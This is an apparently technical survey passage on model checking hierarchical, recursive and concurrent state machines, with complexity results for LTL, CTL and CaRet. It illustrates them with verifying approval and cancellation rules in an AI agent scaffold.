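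The factor of a² can cancel the benefit in a shallow hierarchy. With five monitor states other than *bad*, the worst case for the running example would be 25 × 19 = 475 entries with the hierarchy and 5 × 87 = 435 pairs after flattening. A rule with a deadline of a few steps could easily need that many states. With one more level, the hierarchical check again has the smaller worst case, with 675 entries against 2,190 pairs. For a small scaffold with little reuse, flattening may therefore be simpler and no slower.

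### Liveness properties and LTL

To check a liveness property, the checker replaces the monitor with a Büchi automaton that accepts the runs that violate the property. A Büchi automaton is a finite automaton that reads infinite runs and accepts a run if it can pass through accepting states infinitely often. The checker then searches the product for a reachable cycle that contains an accepting state.

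The follow-through rule requires that a write eventually follow every approval. The automaton for this rule needs two states. It starts in *watching*, where it can stay whatever event occurs. At any approval it may move to *waiting*, an accepting state, where it can stay only as long as no write occurs. Because the automaton is nondeterministic, it accepts a run if it can move to *waiting* at some approval and stay there forever.

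The running example satisfies the follow-through rule because the only edge out of *approve* leads to *write*. Suppose the developer adds an edge from *approve* to *fail*, for approved actions that the tool rejects. A run can now go from *approve* through *fail* to *stop*. A finished run repeats its last state forever, so the product contains a cycle at *stop* with the automaton in *waiting*, and the rule is violated.

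That cycle stays at one node, but a cycle can also pass through boxes. Suppose the *ok* exit of task 4 led back to task 1, so that the agent could work forever, and the developer asked whether some run writes infinitely often. To answer this, the checker must determine whether a run can get from TASK's entry to its *ok* exit and write on the way.

Alur therefore extends the stored result for each machine. It records whether a run that enters the machine can reach a cycle through a target node without leaving. It also records, for each exit, whether a run can reach it by way of a target, only without passing a target, or not at all. The checker uses this information to replace each box with a small graph:

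- The graph has one node for the box's entry and one for each exit.
- An edge leads from the entry to every exit that a run can reach.
- An exit counts as a target if a run can reach it by way of a target.
- If the called machine contains a reachable cycle through a target, the entry counts as a target and gets an edge to itself.

The calling machine then has no boxes left, and the checker can look for cycles in it as in any flat machine. In the example, a run can reach TASK's *ok* exit through a write, so the loop through the four tasks contains a target and some run writes infinitely often. The checker processes each machine once, in linear time.

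Alur and Yannakakis do the same during the search by interleaving two depth-first searches, the main one described above and an auxiliary one. Whenever the main search backs up from a target node, the auxiliary search starts there. If it meets a vertex on the main search's current path, it has found a cycle through the target. When the main search backs up from a box, the auxiliary search also continues from the box's exits that a run can reach through a target. Each search visits each vertex at most once, so cycle detection also takes O(|K|) time.

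This method depends on the order in which the main search finishes with the vertices. In the on-the-fly paper's more general model, a search may discover a new exit of a machine long after moving on from a box that calls that machine. Alur and colleagues explain that this breaks the order, so they use a different algorithm that groups states that can all reach one another.

To check an LTL formula φ, the checker translates its negation into a Büchi automaton with O(2^|φ|) states, where |φ| is the length of the formula. Replacing both a and |A| with 2^|φ| in the bound for the product gives a factor of 2^|φ| · 2^|φ| · 2^|φ| = 8^|φ|, so the check takes O(|K|·8^|φ|) time. For a flat machine, the bound is O(|F|·2^|φ|).

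Checking the approval rule takes far less computation than the factor 8^|φ| suggests. The rule contains 11 operators and labels, which makes the factor 8^11, or about 8.6 billion. But the amount of computation depends on the automaton that the checker actually uses, and the monitor for this rule has only three states. Alur and Yannakakis point out that formulas and automata are usually very small in practice, while the system is very large.

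### Lower bounds

Alur and Yannakakis show that reachability in hierarchical machines is P-complete, even if every machine has only one exit, so it is among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time. Reachability in a flat machine probably needs less memory, because a nondeterministic algorithm can solve it using memory that grows only logarithmically with the machine's size.

The proof encodes a two-player game on a graph. Player 1 chooses the next move at some vertices and player 2 chooses at the others, and player 1 wins by reaching a target. For each vertex and each number of moves left, the construction has a machine with one entry and one exit. A run can get from the entry to the exit exactly when player 1 can win from that vertex within that number of moves.

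At a target vertex, the machine is a single edge from entry to exit. At any other vertex, it has two boxes, one for each possible next move. If player 1 chooses, the boxes are side by side, and a run only has to get through one of them. If player 2 chooses, the boxes are in a row, and a run has to get through both. The boxes in a row correspond to the rule that combines two derived facts. The description stays small because many boxes share the machine for the same position.

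This lower bound matters little to a developer, since the search still takes linear time. It mainly suggests that the search would be hard to speed up by splitting it across many processors, as computer scientists believe is generally true of P-complete problems.

LTL model checking for hierarchical machines is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. It is already PSPACE-complete for flat machines, so hierarchy does not raise its complexity class. Alur and Yannakakis show that polynomial memory is enough by following a run through the flat product without storing the whole product. Their method stores little more than the current state, which is a short list of boxes, a node and an automaton state. This saves memory but can take exponential time, so it does not replace the algorithm that works on the hierarchy.

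All the polynomial bounds assume that the automaton for the rule is flat. One might want to write a complicated rule as a hierarchical automaton too, such as one requiring an agent to undo a series of actions in reverse order. But checking whether two hierarchical automata accept a common string is PSPACE-complete, and Alur writes that "there is no way around expansion" in that case.

Deciding whether two hierarchical automata accept a common string is as hard as predicting what a computer with limited memory will do. A small hierarchical automaton can recognize the strings w#wᴿ, in which a string is followed by its reversed copy. Alur uses this by writing the computer's successive memory contents one after another, with every other one reversed. One automaton can check every step from a normal copy to a reversed one, and another can check every step from a reversed copy to a normal one,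 so only a correct computation satisfies both.

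## How exits, knowledge of the caller and recursion change the cost

The checker can use one summary of a machine for every box that calls it because, for the rules checked so far, what happens inside the machine does not depend on the caller. This is not true of rules that mention the caller directly, or of rules about what could still happen after a given state, which depends on where control goes when the machine returns. For these rules, the checker has to distinguish between calls to the same machine, and in the worst case it needs as many copies of the machine as flattening makes. Recursion causes a different problem by making the flat machine infinite.

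### Rules about possible futures

LTL describes single runs, while CTL describes what is possible from each state. CTL formulas put E ("on some run from here") or A ("on every run from here") in front of each temporal operator. Three forms are enough to define the rest:

- EX p: p holds in at least one next state.
- E(p U q): some run from here satisfies p U q.
- EG p: on some run from here, p holds at every position.

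EF p is short for E(true U p) and means that p is still possible. AG p is short for ¬EF¬p. The rule "from every state, a restart remains possible" is written AG EF restart.

A program checks a CTL formula on a flat machine by working through the subformulas from smallest to largest and marking every state where each one holds. This takes O(|F|·|φ|) time, which is less than the bound for LTL. In a hierarchical machine, however, a subformula can be true at a node in one box and false at the same node in another.

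Alur and Yannakakis illustrate this with a program that sends a message. Its top machine has two boxes, try1 and try2, which call the same machine to send the message and wait. The called machine exits through *ok* if a valid acknowledgement arrives and through *fail* otherwise. After a failure in try1 the program tries again, and after a failure in try2 it goes to *abort*. The formula EX abort is therefore false at *fail* in try1 and true at *fail* in try2.

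The algorithm therefore splits the called machine into two copies, and EX abort holds at *fail* in only one of them. Each box then calls the copy that matches what follows the box. The algorithm repeats this for every temporal operator in the formula, starting with the innermost. After each round, the part of the formula just processed has the same truth value in all reachable states that end in the same node.

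An "until" formula takes more work, because a run may satisfy E(p U q) inside the called machine or only after leaving it. Suppose each machine has one exit. The algorithm goes through the machines from the lowest upward and gives each one a mark:

- YES, if some run from the entry satisfies p U q before leaving the machine.
- MAYBE, if the machine is not a YES but some run gets from the entry to the exit with p true all the way.
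- NO, in all other cases.

When the algorithm processes a caller, it treats each box as an ordinary vertex with one of these marks. It then makes two copies of each machine, one for boxes where the formula holds on leaving and one for boxes where it does not.

In the running example, a developer might ask where a human approval is still possible, written EF approve. The answer is always yes at *choose*. At *read*, *write* and the *ok* exit of TOOL STEP, it is yes in eleven of the twelve contexts and no in step 3 of task 4, after which the agent is done. The algorithm therefore needs two copies of TOOL STEP. It also needs two copies of TASK, because the last step calls the "no" copy only in task 4. Including the 7 vertices of ORCHESTRATOR, the total is 7 + 2 × 6 + 2 × 6 = 31 vertices, compared with 19 before the split and 87 states in the flat machine.

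### The effect of the number of exits

If every machine has one exit, each temporal operator at most doubles the description, so checking a formula takes O(|K|·2^|φ|) time. With two exits, the formula may hold after both, after only the first, after only the second, or after neither, so one operator can require four copies of a machine. With up to d exits it can require 2^d copies, and the bound becomes

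O(|K| · 2^(|φ|·d)).

In the example above, TOOL STEP and TASK have two exits each but needed only two copies, because no approval can follow *fail*.

A sub-workflow might have four exits, for success, failure, timeout and a request for help. A formula with three temporal operators could then produce up to 2^12 = 4,096 copies of each machine. But the algorithm can discard any copy that no box calls, and every remaining copy belongs to at least one chain of boxes from the top. TOOL STEP therefore needs at most 12 copies, the number that flattening makes. The exponential bound matters only for hierarchies large enough to have that many contexts.

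LTL checking avoids this extra computation because its summaries list only the exits that a run can reach. Alur and Yannakakis describe LTL checking as local and CTL checking as global. An LTL check only has to determine whether some run from the initial state breaks the rule. If a CTL formula has one operator inside another, the check must determine whether the inner part is true at each reachable state. Both checks take time linear in the size of a flat machine, but in a hierarchical machine only the local check can reuse one analysis of a component wherever that component appears.

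The exponential growth is probably unavoidable, because CTL checking is PSPACE-complete if the formula can grow, even with one exit per machine. The proof encodes quantified Boolean formulas, such as "there is an x such that for every y, x or y is true". Each variable has a machine with two boxes, one for true and one for false, which both call the machine for the next variable. A chain of open boxes then represents one assignment of truth values, and the single node of the lowest machine occurs in 2^n contexts for n variables. After leaving the "true" box for x, a run passes a node labelled x. The CTL formula can therefore test each variable's value from a state inside the boxes, using EF x for x.

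With several exits, the problem is PSPACE-complete even for one short, fixed formula:

EG(p ∧ (q → EX(¬p ∧ EF r))).

Here the machine grows with the Boolean formula, whereas before the CTL formula grew. The lowest machine has a node labelled q for each clause of the Boolean formula, with edges to exits for the variables or negated variables in that clause. The enclosing boxes route an exit to a node labelled r only if the current assignment makes its variable or negated variable true. The CTL formula therefore requires a path on which every clause has at least one true member. For a "there is" variable the path goes through one of the two boxes, and for a "for every" variable it goes through both in turn. The lowest machine needs 2n + 1 exits, a number that grows with n, so this result does not conflict with the linear time for a fixed formula and a fixed number of exits.

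### Hierarchical games

Splitting machines is one way to check CTL on a hierarchy. Another, which Aminof, Kupferman and Murano (2012) present in *Improved model checking of hierarchical systems*, is to turn the problem into a game between two players. The first tries to show that the formula holds, and the second tries to refute it. The first player picks the next state when the formula says that some next state has a property, and the second player picks it when the formula says that every next state does. The formula holds if the first player can win whatever the second player does.

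The game is hierarchical because it combines the hierarchical machine with an automaton for the formula. A part that occurs in many contexts is still defined only once, and a solver can extract information about it without expanding it in each context.

This approach covers several branching-time logics, including the μ-calculus, which is more expressive than CTL. Aminof and colleagues show that μ-calculus checking on hierarchical systems needs only polynomial memory and that its time grows polynomially with the depth of the hierarchy, whereas flattening can take time exponential in the depth. The lower bounds for CTL still apply, so the time presumably remains exponential in some other measure, such as the size of the formula or the number of exits.

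They also describe a way to simplify a system before checking it while keeping its hierarchy. The checker merges states and whole sub-systems into abstract ones, and refines the result where it is too coarse.

### Rules that mention the caller

In Alur and Yannakakis's model, only nodes have labels, so *write* in task 4 has the same label as *write* in task 1. They say this restriction is important for their algorithms and bounds. It rules out some ordinary requirements, such as "no write in the fourth task", which a developer might want if the last task only reports on the others.

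The developer can express this rule by giving the fourth task its own definitions. Task 4 calls a second copy of TASK, whose steps call a second copy of TOOL STEP, where the label *write* becomes *write in task 4*. The description again has 7 + 2 × 6 + 2 × 6 = 31 vertices, and the ordinary search can look for the new label. The search finds it because the agent may write in any step. To prevent these writes, the developer can remove the edges into *write* and *approve* from only the second copy of TOOL STEP.

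Expressing a rule about a single context in this way at most doubles the size of the description, however deep the hierarchy is, because a chain of boxes passes through each machine at most once. For example, "no write in step 2 of task 3" also needs one extra copy each of TASK and TOOL STEP, which gives 31 vertices.

Checking takes more work when a rule treats more contexts differently. If each of the twelve tool steps has its own limits on what the agent may write, TOOL STEP needs twelve copies and TASK needs four. The description then has 7 + 4 × 6 + 12 × 6 = 103 vertices, more than the 87 states of the flat machine, so keeping the hierarchy does not reduce the checker's work.

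### Labels on boxes

La Torre, Napoli and colleagues (2008), in *Verification of scope-dependent hierarchical state machines*, extend the model so that boxes can have labels too, which everything inside them inherits. In the running example, the developer could give the box task 4 the label *fourth* and check that no run reaches a state with both *fourth* and *write*, without copying any definitions by hand.

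A hierarchical machine with labelled boxes can be exponentially smaller than any equivalent machine without them. For example, one version of the digital clock labels its boxes with the hour and the minute, so a rule can refer to the exact time 10:20:20. This version has 150 vertices because each machine gets separate entry and exit nodes. Without labelled boxes, a hierarchical machine would need at least 86,400 nodes to distinguish all the times, as many as the flat clock has states.

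Inherited labels make checking harder. Reachability takes linear time in the basic model, but here it is NP-complete when the target is an arbitrary Boolean formula over the labels. The proof builds a chain of machines, one for each variable. Each machine runs through two boxes in turn, one labelled with the variable and one without that label, and both call the next machine. The innermost states then carry every combination of labels, and a run can reach all of them. Finding a state that satisfies the target formula is therefore the same as finding an assignment that makes the formula true, which is the standard NP-complete problem.

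La Torre and colleagues also give an algorithm that is fast for many simple targets. It goes through the machines from the top down and fills in whatever it already knows about the labels. For the target "*fourth* and *write*", the search would proceed as follows:

1. At tasks 1 to 3, *fourth* is false both at the box and everywhere inside it, so the target is impossible and the search skips these boxes.
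2. At task 4, *fourth* is true, so the remaining target is just *write*.
3. The search enters TASK and then TOOL STEP with this remaining target, and finds *write*.

The algorithm can sometimes visit each machine only once, but in general it has to revisit a machine for each different remaining target. This gives a bound of O(|M|·2^|φ|), where |M| is the size of the machine with labelled boxes and φ is the target formula.

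The search takes O(|M|·|φ|) time if two conditions hold. No vertex may repeat a label of a box that contains it, and the target must be a list of alternatives, each specifying only which labels are present and which are absent. If only one condition holds, the problem remains NP-hard. The first condition is natural when each label, such as the hour or the task number, describes one level of the hierarchy. A label such as *sandboxed*, which a developer might put on boxes at several levels, would violate it.

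For temporal rules, the checker copies each machine for every set of labels that the machine can inherit. LTL checking takes O(|M|·16^|φ|) time, compared with O(|K|·8^|φ|) in the basic model. If no vertex repeats a label of a box that contains it, the factor drops back to 8^|φ|, so the description is smaller without a worse time bound. CTL checking needs these copies in addition to the copies for exits, which gives a bound of O(|M|·2^(|φ|·d + p)), where p is the number of different labels in the formula.

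*Graded CTL Model Checking for Test Generation* (Napoli and Parente, 2011) uses machines with labelled boxes to generate tests. It extends CTL so that a formula can require more than k different runs with a given property, which lets a checker return several counterexamples at once. One example, based on the message-sending program, is the false claim that a failure in the first attempt always leads to *abort*. The claim mentions the caller because it applies only to failures in the first attempt. In the counterexample, try1 fails and try2 succeeds. Counting runs multiplies the exponent of the time bound by a factor that grows only with the logarithm of k.

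### Recursion

So far, each machine has called only machines further down the list, but an agent that can delegate work may break this rule. If delegation is an ordinary tool, as in some of the scaffolds Rombaut read, a sub-agent with the same tools can also delegate.

To model this, we add a box *delegate*, which calls TASK, to the repaired TOOL STEP, in which the agent can write only after an approval. An edge leads to the box from *choose*, and its *ok* and *fail* exits lead to TOOL STEP's *ok* and *fail*. TASK calls TOOL STEP, which can now call TASK again. The flat machine has a state for every chain of boxes. These chains can be arbitrarily long, so the machine has infinitely many states, and a checker that flattens first will never finish.

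In *Analysis of Recursive State Machines*, Alur and colleagues study machines of this kind, which may also have several entries. Benedikt, Godefroid and Reps independently developed the same extension in *Model Checking of Unrestricted Hierarchical State Machines* (2001).

Recursive state machines are equivalent to pushdown systems, a standard model for programs with recursive procedures. A pushdown system is a finite machine with a stack, of which it can read only the top. The stack corresponds to the chain of open boxes. When a called machine returns, it passes back only which exit it used, and the pushdown system records this in its control state. Alur and colleagues show that if every component of a recursive machine has one exit, the machine corresponds to a pushdown system with one control state. Some multi-exit machines have no single-exit equivalent.

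The depth-first search for hierarchical machines no longer works, because it can now reach a call to TASK before the summary of TASK is complete. But the three rules for deriving reachability facts are still valid. The checker applies them until they produce no new facts, which is called reaching a fixed point.

With the monitor for the approval rule, the computation needs more than one round. The first round leaves out what happens after *delegate* returns, because there are no results for TASK yet. The second round uses the first round's results.

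| Machine and monitor state at entry | Exits found in round 1 | Added in round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| TOOL STEP, clean | ok/clean, ok/tainted, fail/clean | fail/tainted |
| TOOL STEP, tainted | ok/clean, ok/tainted, fail/tainted | fail/clean |
| TASK, clean | ok/clean, ok/tainted, fail/clean, fail/tainted | nothing |
| TASK, tainted | ok/clean, ok/tainted, fail/clean, fail/tainted | nothing |

TOOL STEP from *clean* gains the exit fail/tainted because a delegated task can read a page in its first step and fail in its second. A third round adds no exits, since both machines now have every combination of exit and monitor state other than *bad*. The monitor never enters *bad*, so the approval rule holds however deeply the agents delegate.

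The computation always ends because there are only finitely many facts and the checker never removes one. Each fact connects an entry and a vertex of one machine, with their monitor states, and contains no information about the rest of the stack.

Real scaffolds may limit how deeply agents can delegate. If the limit is three, the developer can avoid recursion by writing out a separate TASK and TOOL STEP for each level. This gives 58 vertices, while the flat machine has 3,363 states. The recursive description has 20 vertices and covers every limit, because a run that respects a limit is also a run of the unlimited machine. But if the limited machine is safe and the unlimited one is not, the recursive check will report a violation that cannot occur under the limit.

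### Entries and exits in recursive machines

Finding all reachable nodes of a recursive machine takes O(n·θ²) time and O(n·θ) space, where n is the size of the description. Each component machine has a number of entries and a number of exits, and θ is the largest value, across all the machines, of the smaller of these two numbers. The smaller number is enough because the checker can record which vertices each entry can reach if a machine has few entries, or which vertices can reach each exit if it has few exits.

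Every machine in the running example has one entry, so θ is 1 and the time is linear even with *delegate*. The cubic worst case arises only when a machine has many entries and many exits. Alur and colleagues think a much better bound is unlikely, because it would also give faster algorithms for several well-studied problems, including parsing a string with a given grammar.

The following table gives the cost in terms of the machine's size, for a fixed rule. EXPTIME-complete problems are among the hardest that an algorithm can solve in exponential time.

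| Type of machine | Reachability and LTL | CTL |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical, one exit | linear | linear |
| Hierarchical, several exits | linear | PSPACE-complete |
| Recursive, one exit | linear | linear |
| Recursive, one entry and several exits | linear | EXPTIME-complete |
| Recursive, several entries and exits | cubic | EXPTIME-complete |

Recursion therefore adds little computation when checking safety rules on agents with one entry per workflow. Combining a CTL rule with workflows that have several exits is best avoided.

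Recursion also lets a run go on forever in a new way. In the example, an agent can choose *delegate*, the sub-agent can choose *delegate*, and so on, without any call returning. No state of the flat machine repeats, because the chain of boxes keeps growing. The checker can still find such runs by building a finite graph from the summaries. It adds an edge from each box's entry to every exit a run can reach, and another from the box into the called machine. A reachable cycle that includes an edge into a called machine means there is a run with unbounded nesting. A developer can check separately for runs that loop at a bounded depth and runs that delegate without end, within the same time bound.

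Recursion also makes rules about the caller harder to state, because a list of possible calling contexts would be infinite. *Model-Checking LTL with Regular Valuations for Pushdown Systems* (Esparza, Kučera and Schwoon, 2003) lets a label depend on the whole stack, provided that a finite automaton reading the stack can decide whether the label applies. For example, a label can mark the states in which the agent is inside at least two delegated tasks. Earlier methods allowed a label to depend only on the control state and the top of the stack.

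### Matching calls with returns

LTL cannot express that a condition must hold when a particular call returns. Suppose an agent may lock a file before delegating a task, and the developer wants every task that starts with the file locked to return with it unlocked. The sub-agent may delegate further tasks in the same way, so checking the rule requires matching each return to its own call, which a finite automaton cannot do when calls can nest to unlimited depth.

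Alur, Etessami and Madhusudan, in *A Temporal Logic of Nested Calls and Returns*, introduce a logic for such rules, called CaRet. It marks each position of a run as a call, a return or an internal step, and provides three ways to move from one position to another:

- The global next position is the ordinary next position of LTL.
- The abstract next position of a call is its matching return. From any other position it is the next one in the same machine, if there is one.
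- The caller position is the most recent call that has not yet returned.

Each of these has its own versions of "next" and "until". If Xᵃ is "next" in the abstract sense, the rule about the file is

G((call ∧ task ∧ locked) → Xᵃ unlocked).

This formula also requires every such call to return. Replacing Xᵃ unlocked with ¬Xᵃ¬unlocked drops that requirement, so that a task may run forever.

The "until" operator that follows callers can express conditions on the call stack. One of the paper's examples requires that a program call module A only from within module B, with no call to module C in between. The same pattern could require an agent to upload files only within a task the user has approved, and not through a sub-agent that the task started.

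Both the machine and the CaRet rule can count nested calls, and it is undecidable in general whether two pushdown systems have a run in common. CaRet avoids this problem because its rules follow the same calls and returns as the machine, so one stack is enough for both. At each call, the checker pushes the box onto the stack, together with the parts of the formula that hold there. At the matching return, it pops them and checks that the return meets the formula's requirements.

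Checking a CaRet formula takes |S|·θ²·2^O(|φ|) time, where |S| is the size of the recursive machine. The problem is EXPTIME-complete, as it is for LTL on recursive machines, so CaRet's extra expressiveness does not raise the complexity class. However, Alur, Etessami and Madhusudan also consider a "within" operator, which applies a formula only to the part of the run between a call and its return. Adding this operator raises the complexity to doubly exponential time.

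## Parallel regions, shared variables and transitions that cross levels

The machines so far have been sequential, with control in one place at a time, and have stored nothing except their position. Alur and Yannakakis proved their results for machines of this kind. Statecharts also have parallel regions, variables, and transitions that start or end deep inside another state. These features let something outside a machine affect what happens inside it after control has entered, but summaries are based on the assumption that nothing can.

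### Tasks that run at the same time

Suppose the orchestrator starts all four tasks at once and waits for them to finish. A task that finishes early stays at *ok* or *fail*. Each task can be in any of its 21 flat states whatever the others are doing, so together they have 21⁴ = 194,481 combinations, compared with 87 states in the sequential version. If the three steps inside each task also run at once, a task has 3 + 6³ = 219 states and the four tasks have about 2.3 billion combinations, although the description stays about the same length.

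Summaries no longer reduce this work. Take the repaired TOOL STEP, in which the agent can write only after an approval. When the tasks run in sequence, every run obeys the approval rule. When they run at once, and one monitor reads the events of all four, two tasks can break it together:

| Move | Task 1 | Task 2 | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human approves task 1's write | *approve* | *choose* | clean |
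| Task 2 reads a web page | *approve* | *read* | tainted |
| Task 1 writes | *write* | *read* | bad |

The summary of TOOL STEP from *clean* omits this run because the checker computed it assuming that only the step's own events change the monitor's state. A corrected summary would have to allow for a state change at every node where another task might act. The possible changes depend on the other tasks' positions, so the checker must again explore combinations of positions.

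The run in the table is harmful only if what task 2 reads can influence what task 1 writes, for instance through a shared memory. If the tasks share nothing, the developer can give each task its own monitor. Then no task affects another's verdict, and the checker can analyse TASK once, with summaries, as in the sequential case.

### The cost of combining hierarchy and concurrency

*Communicating Hierarchical State Machines* (Alur, Kannan and Yannakakis, 1999) studies machines that combine nesting and parallel composition in any order. Parallel components synchronize on shared symbols, so a transition with a given symbol occurs only if every component that uses the symbol takes a transition with it at the same time. The table shows the complexity class of reachability for these machines and some simpler ones.

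| Features | Flat | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|
| Neither concurrency nor variables | logarithmic memory | P |
| Boolean variables | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| Concurrency | PSPACE | EXPSPACE |
| Concurrency and Boolean variables | PSPACE | EXPSPACE |

Reachability for communicating hierarchical machines is EXPSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that can be solved with an exponential amount of memory. The problem is polynomial for machines with hierarchy alone, but adding hierarchy to concurrent machines raises its complexity by a further exponential.

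Alur sketches the proof, which rests on a small machine that can compare two exponentially long strings. The simplest component reads one symbol and checks that the symbol 2ⁿ places later is the same. The next machine runs two copies of this component in parallel, with the second starting one symbol later. Each later machine runs two copies of the previous one, with twice the delay between them. After n doublings, the machine contains 2ⁿ copies of the simplest component, one for each position in the string, but its description has size only O(n) because the copies share definitions. Such a machine can check that each step of a computer with exponentially large memory follows from the previous step.

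Yannakakis warns that these lower bounds may be too pessimistic, because they depend on short descriptions of systems with exponentially many parallel parts. An agent scaffold that starts four or even forty tasks is not such a system. Yannakakis also describes restrictions that make the problem easier.

If all the concurrency is at the top level, as in the example with four parallel tasks, reachability is PSPACE-complete, as it is for flat concurrent machines. It is also in PSPACE if parallel components never synchronize on events inside their nested machines. A checker can then solve it in O(k·n^w) time, where k is the number of hierarchical and parallel combinations in the description, n is the largest number of nodes in one machine, and w is the largest number of components in parallel. If the example met this condition, each task would contribute only the six vertices of TASK, giving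 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations instead of 194,481. The approval rule does not meet the condition because its monitor has to read events inside TOOL STEP.

Concurrency is easier to handle at the bottom of the hierarchy. Yannakakis shows this for message sequence charts, which show the messages that processes exchange and can be combined into hierarchies. If every process must finish its part of one chart before any process starts the next, a chart with k processes and l events per process becomes a flat machine with up to l^k states. The hierarchy above it adds no further complexity. Without that condition, checking a property given by a Büchi automaton is undecidable in general.

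The same reasoning applies to a tool step that fetches three pages at once and waits for all of them. If each fetch is either waiting, running or finished, the step gains 27 combinations. The checker explores them inside TOOL STEP and reuses the summary in all twelve contexts. If a top-level machine handles five customer accounts in sequence and each account runs four parallel tasks, the checker explores the 194,481 combinations once for each monitor state at entry, not once for each account.

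Recursion can make model checking undecidable. No algorithm can decide, for every pair of pushdown systems, whether they have a run in common, so none can check every system in which two agents delegate recursively to unlimited depth and synchronize as they run.

### Shared and local variables

Suppose the scaffold allows at most nine writes in a run and keeps the count in a global variable. The variable has ten values, so the sequential example's flat machine grows from 87 to as many as 870 states. Summaries must include both the count at a tool step's entry, which affects what the step may do, and the count at its exit, which the caller needs. As with the states of a monitor, this can square the factor of ten, so the hierarchical check may need 10 × 10 × 19 = 1,900 entries, more than twice the size of the flat machine.

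A local variable adds fewer entries than a shared one. Suppose TASK instead retries failed steps and counts its retries, up to nine, in a variable that starts at zero and that TOOL STEP cannot access. One summary of TOOL STEP then covers every value of the count. TASK has at most 6 × 10 = 60 combinations of vertex and count, and ORCHESTRATOR's entries do not include the count. The total is 60 + 6 + 7 = 73 entries, compared with up to 843 flat states. The checker can discard the count when control leaves TASK. Alur, Grosu and McDougall's checker, described in *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Hierarchical Reactive Machines*, does this by storing only the variables in scope at the current position.

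In *Analysis of Boolean Programs*, Godefroid and Yannakakis work out how much harder variables make model checking in general. A Boolean program has procedures, which may be recursive, and variables that are either true or false. Such programs became popular through SLAM, a project that checked Windows device drivers. SLAM kept the procedures and control flow of a C program but replaced its data with Boolean variables, each recording whether a chosen condition on the data held.

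A Boolean program is a recursive state machine with variables. If at most m variables are in scope at any point, a checker can remove them by expanding the program into a machine up to 2^m times as large. Godefroid and Yannakakis show that exponential time is unavoidable in the worst case, but that the complexity depends heavily on how much information passes between procedures at each call. A program is "I/O bounded" if a fixed constant limits the number of inputs, outputs, entries and exits of each procedure and the number of global variables. Procedures may have any number of internal variables. The complexity classes below are for reachability, and every entry except P is a completeness result.

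| Type of program | No limit on information across calls | I/O bounded |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive | EXPTIME | PSPACE |
| Not recursive | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| Not recursive, no loops, nondeterministic | PSPACE | NP |
| Not recursive, no loops, deterministic | PSPACE | P |

The hardness proof for programs without recursion encodes quantified Boolean formulas much as the proof for CTL does, except that each procedure passes the values chosen so far to the next one as inputs. With recursion, a single procedure can simulate a more powerful computer by passing that computer's entire memory in every call. Both constructions pass more information as the problem grows, which an I/O bounded program cannot do.

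For I/O bounded programs, the checker can list every combination of values at a procedure's entry and exit. It then computes summaries until they reach a fixed point, as for recursive machines, and analyses each procedure as a flat machine with variables. Godefroid and Yannakakis prove that, for all the types in the table, LTL checking has the same complexity as reachability when measured in the size of the program. CTL checking of recursive Boolean programs takes doubly exponential time in the worst case.

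For a scaffold, this favours sub-workflows that take and return a few flags over ones that read and write a large shared store. The running example has no loops, but its choices at *choose* are nondeterministic. With internal variables and a narrow interface, it would belong in the NP row.

### What each statechart feature breaks

A machine's summary covers only its declared exits, so it omits any cross-level transition out of the machine. Bhaduri and Ramesh point out that such transitions make it impossible to define a composite state's meaning without looking at the internal structure of its parts.

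An interrupt is the easiest case to encode. To let a user cancel a task at any moment, the developer adds an exit *cancelled* to both TOOL STEP and TASK. In each machine, every other node and the *cancelled* exit of every box have an edge to this new exit, and ORCHESTRATOR connects the *cancelled* exit of each task to *stop*. This takes two nodes and 16 edges, whereas the flat machine in the earlier example needed 84 arrows. LTL checking stays linear, but for CTL the extra exit can double the number of copies each temporal operator requires.

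A transition into the middle of a machine needs an extra entry, so the checker has to compute another summary. A few such entries do little harm. But if transitions may start and end anywhere, every node becomes both an entry and an exit. A summary of TOOL STEP would then cover up to 36 pairs of nodes instead of one entry and two exits, and every node would be visible to the caller.

Priority rules can make a machine's behaviour depend on its caller. Under STATEMATE's outer-first rule, a tool step can take a transition only if no transition of the surrounding task or orchestrator is ready, so two boxes that call the same machine can behave differently. Under UML's inner-first rule, the machine's own transitions do not depend on the caller in this way.

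The inner-first rule suits summaries but not a stop button, since an agent that always has another step to take would never respond to the button. The *cancelled* exit allows either transition whenever both are ready, so the check covers every run that either priority rule allows. A safety property that passes therefore holds under both rules. However, the check may report false alarms from runs that the scaffold's actual rule excludes.

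Broadcast events violate the assumption that nothing outside a machine acts on it between its entry and its exit. In *And/Or Hierarchies and Round Abstraction*, Grosu encodes an event as a shared Boolean variable. A component sends the event by flipping the variable. A receiver detects it by comparing the variable's current value with its value at the end of the previous round, and several sends in one round count as a single event. This encoding gives events a precise meaning, but the parallel components and the shared variable remain, along with the extra computation they require. The same is true when a developer replaces a transition's test of another region's state with a test of a shared variable.

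With history, the state in which a machine resumes depends on an earlier visit as well as the current call. Bhaduri and Ramesh distinguish shallow history, which restores only the state directly inside the composite state, from deep history, which restores the states at all levels. For a paused TASK, shallow history has to store one of 6 vertices and deep history one of 21 flat states. A developer can encode either as a variable that the caller passes back on re-entry. This is manageable for one paused task, but if the orchestrator can pause all four halfway and resume them in any order, it has to store four positions, and there are again 21⁴ combinations even though only one task runs at a time.

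### Hierarchic reactive modules

One response is to design a modelling language that excludes the features that cause the most trouble. *Reactive Modules* (Alur and Henzinger, 1999) developed a model of concurrent components that supported modular proofs. *Modular Refinement of Hierarchic State Machines* (Alur and Grosu, 2000) extended this modular reasoning to nested control flow with a language called hierarchic reactive modules.

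The basic unit of the language is a mode, a hierarchical machine with a declared interface. The interface lists the mode's entry and exit points and the global variables it may read or write. Transitions from outside can connect only to the entry and exit points. Each mode also has a default exit for interrupts and a default entry that restores the state the mode was in when it was interrupted. Inner transitions take priority over interrupts. Several boxes can refer to the same mode.

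A mode and its environment take turns. The mode runs without interference until it reaches an exit or has no transition it can take. The environment may then change any variable except the mode's local ones before it returns control. Alur, Grosu and McDougall call one turn of a mode a macro-step, and their checker runs top-level modes in parallel by interleaving whole macro-steps.

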